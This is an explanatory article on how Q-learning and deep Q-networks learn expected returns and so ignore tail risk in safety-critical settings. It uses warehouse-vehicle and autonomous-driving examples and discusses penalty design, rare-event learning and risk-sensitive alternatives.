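# Why Q-learning and deep Q-networks ignore risk, and what follows in safety-critical environments

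## What do Q-learning and deep Q-networks compute?

Q-learning is an algorithm for learning by trial and error which action leads to the most reward in each situation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses the same method but replaces the table with a neural network.

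That single number raises a safety concern because it is an expected total, so a rare disaster lowers it only in proportion to the disaster's probability. A separate problem is that the agent, as usually trained, learns that a situation is disastrous only by getting into it. People often confuse the two problems, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the algorithms work.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

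An agent might, for example, control a driverless vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse. The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do, such as the vehicle's position, load, battery charge and sensor readings from the aisles ahead. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as turning into an aisle or waiting. After each action the state changes and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number on a scale that the designers chose, perhaps positive for a delivery and slightly negative for each step of driving. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

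Such a problem is usually formalized as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the problem this way, with both the reward and the next state subject to chance. The Markov condition is hard to meet because the designer must include in the state whatever is needed to predict what happens next. If a forklift stands behind a rack and the state doesn't include it, the agent can't distinguish a dangerous approach from a safe one.

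An agent that cared only about the next reward would never cross the building to make a delivery. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives an example with $\gamma$ at 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task with no fixed end. It can also be interpreted as the agent planning as if the task had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step.

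### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning update

Because rewards and next states are partly random, the same action from the same state can lead to different returns. The *Q-value*, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return (the average weighted by probability) of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent with the correct Q-values needs no further planning, since the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

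Q-values in neighbouring states constrain one another, and the *Bellman optimality equation* expresses how:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the rewards and next states that the environment may produce. So the value of entering an aisle is the average sum of the reward on the way in and the discounted value of the best move from wherever the vehicle ends up.

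Someone who knew all the transition probabilities could solve this equation by dynamic programming, a family of exact methods from the 1950s. A warehouse operator seldom knows them. Q-learning gets by with experience instead, correcting its estimate a little after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The $Q(s,a)$ on the right is the old estimate. The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the *target*, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The whole bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the target minus the old estimate. The *learning rate* $\alpha$ (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the update adds to the old estimate. Because $\alpha$ is normally small, the estimate blends many different targets and so tracks their average.

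Suppose the vehicle drives from the loading dock to a junction, at a cost of 1 in time and energy. Two aisles lead on from the junction, and the table currently holds 10 for aisle A and 8 for aisle B. The old estimate for driving from the dock to the junction is 5, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then:

- target: $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$
- temporal-difference error: $8 - 5 = 3$
- new estimate: $5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 5.3$

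If the same thing happens ten times in all and the junction's own estimates don't change, the estimate rises to about 6.95, on its way to 8. Aisle B doesn't affect the result, because the update uses only the value of the best next action. The 10 for aisle A is itself an estimate, possibly a poor one. Researchers call it *bootstrapping* when an algorithm uses one estimate to improve another. When a step ends the task, as a completed delivery or a crash might, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

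Because of bootstrapping, information about a reward spreads backwards through the table, from each state to the ones before it. Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, illustrates this in *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir on a university web page, with a 500-by-500 grid containing a rewarding target. Partway through learning, the high values have spread only slowly outward from the target, and the agent has formed inefficient "path habits" in the region it already covers.

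### Learning without a model, and the need to explore

Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning it learns values directly from experience without learning to predict the environment. Its table holds only how well each action has tended to turn out, with no prediction of where a forklift will go next.

The algorithm is also *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. The $\max$ in the target uses the best next action by current estimates, whatever the vehicle does next. So the agent can try unusual actions, or learn from records of someone else's driving, and still estimate the value of acting optimally.

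The agent needs that freedom because if it always took the highest-valued action, it might never discover that a neglected aisle was better. Agents usually explore with *epsilon-greedy exploration*, taking a random action with a small probability epsilon and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. With epsilon at 0.1, about one decision in ten is random, made without regard to what the action might do.

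Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1 under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that learning doesn't stall before the values converge, and, most importantly, the agent must try every action in every state an unlimited number of times. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this last condition may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less in a random environment. Watkins later commented in *Turing Award 2025* that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", and that the other half is the control of exploration.

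Q-learning dates from the late 1980s. Watkins, then at Philips Research Laboratories in England, had been reading a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming whose methods assumed complete knowledge of the decision process. He asked what an agent could learn inside such a process without knowing its structure, and answered in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, submitted in May 1989. According to the web page *PhD Thesis*, the thesis described a range of algorithms for this kind of learning and sketched a convergence proof for Q-learning. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, which the 1992 paper then proved.

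### From a table to a deep Q-network

The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents to play video games from the screen. Each state consisted of four successive greyscale images, because a single image leaves out too much of the situation. At 84 by 84 pixels each, the four images contain 28,224 pixel values. An agent will see only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of these values, and with a table, what it learns about one entry doesn't carry over to the others.

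A DQN replaces the table with a neural network, a function with a large set of adjustable parameters, written $\theta$ (theta). The state goes in, and one estimated Q-value comes out for each action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared gap between the target, $y$, and the network's current estimate:

$$L(\theta) = \left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

This is the Q-learning update with a small change to the network's parameters in place of a small change to one table entry. Because all states share those parameters, an experience in one aisle also shifts the estimates for every aisle the network represents similarly, which can make them more or less accurate. The convergence proof for the table version no longer applies, and in practice combining Q-learning with neural networks was notoriously unstable for many years, until two additions made it workable.

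The *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each a record of a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state. The network trains on random samples from this store. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time. They explained that replay allows each experience to be used in many updates, and that learning from consecutive transitions in order is inefficient because they are so similar. They also warned that without a buffer, the current policy determines the next training data. If the best action is currently to go left, the data soon come mostly from the left-hand side, and the estimates can diverge. They noted as a limitation that the buffer treats all transitions as equally important and overwrites old ones when it is full. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary by the developers, called replay critical to the method's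 success and reported that performance deteriorated severely without it.

The *target network* deals with a problem in the target itself. If the same parameters produce both the estimate and the target, every adjustment moves the goal as well, and the network is, in the words of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, "chasing its own tail". A DQN therefore keeps a second copy of the network with older parameters $\theta^-$, and computes the target from that copy:

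$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The copy stays frozen for a set number of training steps, then takes on the current parameters, and the cycle repeats.

The 2013 version, which had a replay buffer but no separate target network, learned seven Atari games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. DeepMind added the target network in the fuller version it published in *Nature* in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, still presents replay and target networks as the two stabilisers of deep value learning, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes them in the same roles. The latter also covers Rainbow, an agent that combines six later improvements to the DQN, including one that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Other details of the 2013 method have held up less well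 as general advice. For example, it clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1, which makes a disaster and a minor setback count the same.

### Safety-critical environments and current uses

An environment is *safety-critical* if an agent's actions there can do serious harm to people, equipment or surroundings. A warehouse with people on the floor is safety-critical, but an Atari game is not, because losing does no harm and the emulator starts another game. A *catastrophic state* is a state whose harm is severe and usually irreversible, such as a collision with a worker. The Markov decision process has no special category for such states. It represents a collision as a reward on the same scale as a delivery, and someone has to choose the number. In the junction example, suppose that aisle A gives a reward of 10 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, which the designers score at −1,000, while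 aisle B always gives 8. After a run of trips without a collision, the table would hold the same 10 and 8 as before, so its values would not reflect the risk.

Recent work on physical operations mostly uses the DQN to choose the next task rather than to control the machine's movements, and tests it in simulation. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Transaction assignment policy in double-deep SBS/RSs by using Deep Q-learning*, studied a storage system in which two robotic shuttles serve 800 storage bays. Whenever a shuttle becomes idle, the DQN picks which of five waiting retrievals it should do next. In their simulated case, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion was 612 seconds, 24% below the best of three fixed rules, which was to always choose the quickest task. Rüdiger, Schenke and Weber (2026), in *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN to choose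 which parcel to lift next from a stacked container, given the positions of the 128 nearest. It chose a liftable parcel 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. The setting was simplified, with neat stacks, parcels of equal weight and no robot arm, and the discount factor was 0, so the network only had to predict whether the next lift would work. Rüdiger and colleagues mention the absence of risk to hardware and personnel as one reason to train in simulation. Neither reward function has a term for an accident. The shuttle system's reward is always positive and depends only on speed, and the lowest reward in the parcel task is −1, for a failed lift.

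## Why does the Bellman update ignore risk?

Q-learning ignores risk because each of its estimates settles at the average of its targets, and two sets of outcomes can have the same average but very different worst cases. This follows from the update rule alone, so longer training doesn't change it.

### Why the estimates settle at the mean

Consider a single table entry, $Q(s,a)$, and suppose for the moment that the estimates for later states stay fixed. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ can come out differently, because the reward and the next state are partly random. The update adds $\alpha(y - Q(s,a))$ to the estimate, so the average change is:

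$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s,a\,] - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The estimate tends to rise when it is below the mean target and fall when it is above it. The average change is zero only when the estimate equals $\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s,a\,]$, the *conditional expectation* of the target, which is the average of $y$ given state $s$ and action $a$.

With a learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, the estimate is the average of the first $n$ targets. For other learning rates, *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) uses a theorem that goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951. By this theorem, if an estimate $X$ follows the rule $X \leftarrow (1-\beta)X + \beta\xi$, where the samples $\xi$ are bounded and share a mean, then $X$ converges to that mean as long as the step sizes $\beta$ shrink at a suitable rate. The Q-learning update can be rearranged into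 the same form, $(1-\alpha)Q + \alpha y$.

Each target is the sum of its mean and a remainder that averages zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) both describe Q-learning this way, as an exact Bellman step plus mean-zero noise. A rare collision contributes to the mean in proportion to its probability. Q-learning treats the rest of the collision's effect, which a safety engineer would call the action's risk, as sampling error, and the shrinking learning rate averages it away.

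In practice the estimates for later states also change, so the targets drift during learning, but this doesn't affect the table's final values. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between their entries to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated application therefore makes every starting table converge to $Q^*$, whose entries are expected returns.

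### When the estimates converge

The requirement in Watkins and Dayan's proof that the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed has an exact form. For every state-action pair, summing over the visits to that pair:

$$\sum \alpha = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum \alpha^2 < \infty$$

The learning rates must add up to infinity so that the estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise averages out. A learning rate of $1/n$ satisfies both conditions, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit while $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to about 1.64. A rate of $1/n^2$ shrinks too fast, and the estimate can stall before it reaches the mean. A constant rate never shrinks, so the estimate keeps jumping with each new target.

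As Regehr and Ayoub point out, the first sum can be infinite only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often, so the step-size condition already requires infinitely many visits. Epsilon-greedy exploration can meet that requirement only in some environments. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* assumes that every state is reachable from the start and that the agent can't get trapped in a set of states where the task never ends. A trapped agent would visit every pair outside that set only finitely often.

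*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that Q-learning converges when the data come from one continuous run of experience. Zhang wanted a computer-checked proof because published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have contained serious errors, including in peer-reviewed papers and a well-known textbook. Under the theorem's conditions, more training brings the table closer to the expected return, so Q-learning's risk-neutrality isn't caused by too little training.

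### Squared loss gives the same answer

A DQN has no table entries to average. It adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared gap between target and estimate, but this leads to the same mean. For any fixed estimate $q$, the average squared gap splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-q)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y]-q\right)^2$$

The variance of the target, $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, doesn't depend on $q$, so a wider spread raises the loss by the same amount for every $q$ and leaves the minimum at $q = \mathbb{E}[y]$. A network that shares parameters across many states may not reach this value, but it is still the value the network is trained to predict.

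The choice of loss therefore determines the agent's attitude to risk, as Delage (2025) explains in the conference slides *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*. With other losses, the same procedure learns other summaries of the outcomes, some of which give bad outcomes extra weight. Not every alternative is safer than the mean. Minimising the absolute gap, for example, gives the median. If an aisle has a collision once in 1,000 trips, its median outcome is an uneventful trip, so an agent that learned medians would ignore the collision.

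### The two-aisle example

In the junction example, aisle A pays 10 on an uneventful trip but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision scored at −1,000, while aisle B always pays 8. To keep the arithmetic simple, the task ends when the vehicle leaves the aisle or crashes, so each target is just the reward. The correct Q-value for aisle A is then:

$$0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 8.99$$

Since 8.99 is more than 8, the agent takes aisle A on every trip, apart from any random exploration. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of collisions is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. Even with the collision penalty included, the agent collects 990 more points on average than in aisle B. The choice is correct if −1,000 accurately measures how bad a collision is and the operator cares only about the average. Many operators would give up the extra 0.99 per trip to avoid the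 collision, but Q-learning has no term for that preference.

How dangerous would aisle A have to be before the agent switched? If $p$ is the probability of a collision, the two aisles are equally good when:

$$10(1-p) - 1{,}000p = 8$$

The solution is $p = 2/1{,}010$, about 0.002, or one collision in 505 trips. Below that rate the agent always prefers aisle A, and above it the agent always prefers aisle B. A collision leaves the agent 1,010 points worse off than an uneventful trip, and aisle A is 2 points better than aisle B on an uneventful trip. At the switching point, 505 of these 2-point gains therefore offset one collision. A larger penalty would lower the switching point, but the agent would still trade collisions against small gains at a fixed rate.

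These numbers assume that the estimates have settled. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, a single collision would lower the estimate for aisle A from 10 to −91. Aisle B would then look better until the agent had made 38 uneventful trips through aisle A. If the agent chose aisle A only through epsilon-greedy exploration, with epsilon at 0.1, that would take about 760 trips in total. During this period, the agent would mostly avoid aisle A because one recent collision had temporarily lowered its estimate too far, though an observer might mistake this for learned caution. Afterwards, the agent would go back to aisle A.

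### Why the spread can't be recovered later

Suppose the warehouse opens a third aisle, C, which always pays 8.99. Aisles A and C have the same Q-value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either:

| Aisle | Possible rewards | Q-value | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (99.9%) or −1,000 (0.1%) | 8.99 | 31.9 | −1,000 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8.99 | 8.99 | 0 | 8.99 |

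The loss of information gets worse at earlier states. The drive from the loading dock to the junction has a reward of $-1$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 8.99 = 7.091$, whether the 8.99 comes from aisle A or aisle C. But the return from the dock has a standard deviation of about 28.7 if the vehicle goes on to take aisle A, and zero if it takes aisle C.

The agent could recover the risk at the junction by recording how much its targets vary, because the −1,000 arrives there as a reward, but this wouldn't work at the dock. Once the junction's estimates have settled, every drive from the dock produces the same target, 7.091, including the drives that end in a collision a moment later.

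Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) report the same effect in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They were working on distributional reinforcement learning, which aims to learn the whole distribution of returns. They first tried learning several summary statistics for each state in a chain and passing them backwards as if they were sampled outcomes. The learned distribution was accurate at the end of the chain, where the random reward arrived, but further back it quickly collapsed to a single point.

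A set of statistics is *Bellman closed* if its values for one state can be calculated from the immediate reward and the values of the same statistics at the next state. The mean is closed by itself because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The variance is closed only in combination with the mean, so an algorithm could learn the variance of a given policy's returns by keeping a second set of estimates alongside those of the mean.

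Computing a policy's variance is still easier than finding the best policy by a measure that includes variance. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the plain mean and a family based on exponentials are the only averages of some function of the return that a backward recursion can optimise exactly. Well-known measures of tail risk, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), aren't known to fit into such a recursion. The expected return is therefore one of the few objectives for which Q-learning's step-by-step method works without modification, which helps explain why it became the default.

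### Agents that take the ledge

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a choice similar to the one between the two aisles. Their agent crossed a grid of two rows and five columns, receiving a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. The short path ran along a ledge, where each step carried a 5% chance that wind would blow the agent off a cliff and restart the environment. The ledge path had an expected return of 4.8, while a longer, safe path always returned 4.

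Clements and colleagues compared four versions of the DQN that differed only in how they selected actions. The two that ranked actions by their mean return learned to take the ledge, while the two that subtracted a penalty for the estimated spread of returns learned the safe path. All four learned the task quickly, so the agents that kept falling did so because they had found the path with the higher expected return, not because they had failed to learn.

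All four versions also learned a distribution of returns, so the two that took the ledge had some information about its risk but didn't use it. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that algorithms that learn a distribution usually reduce it to its mean when they choose an action. To avoid the ledge, an agent must rank actions by something other than the mean.

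### Chance risk and model uncertainty

The collisions in aisle A illustrate *chance risk* (*aleatoric uncertainty*), the variation in outcomes that remains however much the agent learns. After a million trips, the agent may know the collision rate precisely but still can't tell whether the next trip will end in a collision. *Model uncertainty* (*epistemic uncertainty*) is the agent's ignorance of how the environment works, including the collision rate, and more data can reduce it.

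Data on rare events accumulate slowly. If the true collision rate in aisle A is 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision. If the rate is 1 in 500, which is just high enough to make aisle B the better choice, the chance is still 14%. A perfect record over 1,000 trips doesn't show which aisle is better, even for an agent that maximizes only the average return.

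Ordinary Q-learning tracks neither kind of uncertainty. A Q-value of 10 looks the same whether it was estimated from ten trips or ten thousand. Some early versions of the algorithm counted visits to each state-action pair to set the learning rate, but Zhang notes that practitioners rarely do this now.

An agent can be cautious about one kind of uncertainty and indifferent to the other. Suppose the operator believes aisle A is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a collision rate of 1 in 500. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, so the expected reward is still 8.99, and an agent that averages over the two possibilities takes aisle A. An agent that plans for the worse possibility values aisle A at 7.98 and takes aisle B. This second agent is still risk-neutral about chance, because 7.98 is itself an average over trips with and without a collision. If it learned that the rate was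 1 in 1,000, it would switch to aisle A and accept the collisions.

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random, take the expected return under each possible model, and apply a risk measure across the models. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the measure, an agent using a Bellman-style recursion can plan only for the worst model, the best model or the average one. Anything in between requires a different method, such as adding information to the state.

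Confusing model uncertainty with chance risk can make an agent cautious about the wrong things. An untrained network's estimates vary a lot for every action, including safe ones, because it has seen little data. Clements and colleagues trained a pair of auxiliary networks to separate the two. They measured model uncertainty by the difference between the networks' predictions, and chance risk by the spread that both networks predicted. Of their two cautious agents, the one that used this method fell off the cliff less often during training. The other measured risk by the raw spread of a single network's predictions, so it overestimated the chance risk and took longer to find the safe path.

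### Where risk-neutrality comes from

In economics, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between a sure payment and a gamble with the same average payoff. Reinforcement learning uses the term in the same way. Théate and Ernst apply it to policies that result from maximising expected return without regard to risk, and Delage describes this objective as the traditional form of the decision problem. In the original statement of Q-learning, Watkins and Dayan define the agent's task as maximising "total discounted expected reward".

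Andersen's 2022 thesis, which includes experiments in a simulated warehouse, also describes Q-learning as risk-neutral, but attributes this partly to how the algorithm balances exploration and exploitation (trying uncertain actions versus using the best-known one). Exploration does cause accidents, because a random action can be dangerous, but it doesn't make the agent risk-neutral. If the Q-values for the two aisles were calculated from known probabilities, without any exploration, the agent would still take aisle A. And because Q-learning is off-policy, any exploration method that meets the convergence conditions leads to the same table.

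The cliff experiment supports this separation. The cautious agents and one risk-neutral agent explored the same way. At every step they drew a random value for each action around its estimate, with a wider range where model uncertainty was higher, and took the action with the highest draw. They differed in the penalty for spread, which determined the path they learned. The other risk-neutral agent used epsilon-greedy exploration. It also took the ledge and fell more often than any other agent, because its random moves added to the falls caused by the wind. Reducing exploration would have prevented some of those falls, but the agent would still have preferred the ledge.

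### Policy-gradient methods

*Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly to make actions more likely when they lead to higher returns, are also risk-neutral. Suppose such a method controls the probability $x$ of choosing aisle A. The expected reward is $8.99x + 8(1-x)$, or $8 + 0.99x$, which increases with $x$. Training therefore pushes $x$ towards 1, and the agent ends up taking aisle A on every trip, as the Q-learning agent does.

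The Bellman update ignores risk because of the objective it shares with other standard reinforcement learning methods, which is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) presents this problem under the heading "Risk-Neutral RL", whatever algorithm solves it. GRPO, a policy-gradient method used to train language models, is also risk-neutral. It scores each sampled answer by comparing its return with the batch average. *Follow the Winners* (2026) calculates a "risk offset" for several training methods, defined as the gap between the value by which a method in effect ranks its options and their mean return, and finds that GRPO's offset is exactly zero.

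Changing a policy-gradient method's objective can make it sensitive to risk. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) tested this with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. The agents had to cross a space with a "puddle" where the rewards varied widely. The version with the usual objective went straight through the puddle. Two versions with a penalty for variance went around it, and their returns varied 40–50% less, with a similar average return.

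## Can a large enough penalty make a risk-neutral agent safe?

In the two-aisle example, a large enough penalty makes a risk-neutral agent choose the safe aisle, and the same approach works wherever designers know the risks of each choice. But the rarer the accident, the larger the penalty must be and the more trips the agent needs to learn from it. In longer tasks, designers can't express some reasonable attitudes to risk through any penalty unless the state also records the reward the agent has collected so far.

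### The case for maximising an expectation

The best argument for leaving Q-learning's objective alone comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four conditions, each outcome has a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the conditions, which in plain terms are:

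- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to the same coin flip between Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

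An agent that maximises expected utility can still be cautious, because caution can be built into the utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble pays more on average, but $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. Once the utilities reflect this, the certain payment has the higher expected utility. By the same reasoning, if an agent takes aisle A when the operator wishes it wouldn't, the designers set the wrong reward for a collision. If rewards measured true utility, a risk-neutral agent would need no correction.

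The continuity condition also suggests how to find the right number. Keep the rewards of 10 and 8 for uneventful trips, and ask the operator what collision rate $p$ would make the two aisles equally good. The penalty $L$ then has to satisfy:

$$10(1-p) - Lp = 8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{2}{p} - 10$$

The penalty is 1,990 for an operator whose limit is one collision in 1,000 trips, and 1,999,990 if the limit is one in a million.

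By the same formula, if the true collision rate in aisle A is $p$, any penalty above $2/p - 10$ makes the agent prefer aisle B.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a similar formula in tasks with many steps. They wanted a penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. For undiscounted tasks, their answer is to set the reward in unsafe states below:

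$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. $D$ is the largest expected number of steps the task can take under any policy that eventually finishes it. $C$, a measure of the agent's control, is the smallest difference a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. In the two-aisle example, the reward for an uneventful trip is between 8 and 10, $D$ is 1 and $C$ is the collision probability $p$, so the formula gives $-2/p$. At a collision rate of 1 in 1,000, that is −2,000, within 10 points of the exact answer. The theorem's further claim that any smaller penalty leaves the policy unsafe is too strong, since a penalty of 1,991 is enough here.

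To use this formula, designers need to know the risks in advance. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut in which the agent estimates the penalty from the rewards and values it has seen, in effect assuming that $C$ is 1. They tested it with Q-learning on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. The learned penalty grew as slipping became more likely, and it balanced safety and learning time well. In the two-aisle example, though, the penalty would settle at −1,010 after the first collision, which is the −1,000 just received minus the 10 for a good trip. That is about half the penalty needed, so the agent would keep using aisle A.

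### Rarer accidents take longer to learn from

A penalty affects the agent's estimates only through the collisions it experiences. At the break-even penalty, a collision leaves the agent $2/p$ points worse off than an uneventful trip. The variance of the return from aisle A is therefore:

$$\left(\frac{2}{p}\right)^2 p(1-p) \approx \frac{4}{p}$$

Uneventful trips through the two aisles differ by only 2 points, so an estimate of aisle A's value is of little use unless its typical error is about 1 point or less. With simple averaging, that takes about $4/p$ trips:

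| Collision rate in aisle A | Break-even penalty | Standard deviation of the return | Trips for a typical error of 1 point | Expected collisions in those trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,990 | 63 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 199,990 | 632 | 400,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,999,990 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 4 |

The expected number of collisions is the same in every row, but the number of trips grows in proportion to $1/p$. Raising the penalty far above break-even helps only up to a point, because it widens the gap between the two aisles' values but also increases the noise. The ratio of gap to noise on a single trip never exceeds about $\sqrt{p}$, so the agent still needs on the order of $1/p$ trips, with about one collision expected among them.

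*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a matching limit for policy-gradient methods. If the reward is zero except when some event with probability $\varepsilon$ occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of each gradient sample is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The paper is about rare successes, but the proof covers any event, including an accident. Because the size of the reward cancels out of the ratio, the signal from the penalty for a one-in-a-million accident is at most a thousandth of the noise, however large the penalty.

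Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) made this argument about self-driving cars in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In their example, a car learning to overtake receives a total reward between −1 and 1 for a drive without an accident and $-r$ for a drive with one. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the expected reward by $pr$. When that amount is negligible, the car may learn to drive recklessly because it completes more overtakes that way. Keeping the accident rate down to $p$ therefore requires an $r much larger than $1/p$, or well over a billion for a target of one in a billion. The variance of the reward is then about $pr^2$, which equals the $4/p$ of the two-aisle example when $r = 2/p$.

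Policy-gradient methods often reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would not solve the problem, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They conclude that safety should not depend on the reward at all. In their design, the learned part of the system chooses goals, such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. A separate, non-learned planner then looks for a path that meets those goals under hard constraints, such as never coming close to another car's predicted position. The constraints can only be as good as those predictions. The evidence for the design is limited to one merging manoeuvre in a proprietary simulator, which they describe as a demonstration and not a reproducible experiment.

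An agent might learn about disasters from smaller losses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) fits a statistical curve to the worst losses in the data and uses it to estimate losses further out in the tail. In financial hedging, policies trained this way lost less in extreme market scenarios than policies trained on the observed losses alone, at every training sample size tested. The method depends on having small losses that resemble large ones. Market losses come in all sizes, but a vehicle that has never hit anyone may have no minor collisions to extrapolate from.

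### The penalties that designers choose

Designers have often chosen crash penalties far too small for real roads. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and could estimate returns under nine of the reward functions. For each, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed earned the higher return under seven of the nine. One of these gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted almost nothing for collision damage, so a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 501 points and a parked car earned none.

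For the other two, Knox and colleagues used the continuity condition to work out what crash rate each reward function would accept. One of them was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. By their estimates, a successful crossing returned 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and staying put until time ran out −1. If $q$ is the probability of success, driving and staying put are equally good when:

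$$0.8q - 10.1(1-q) = -1$$

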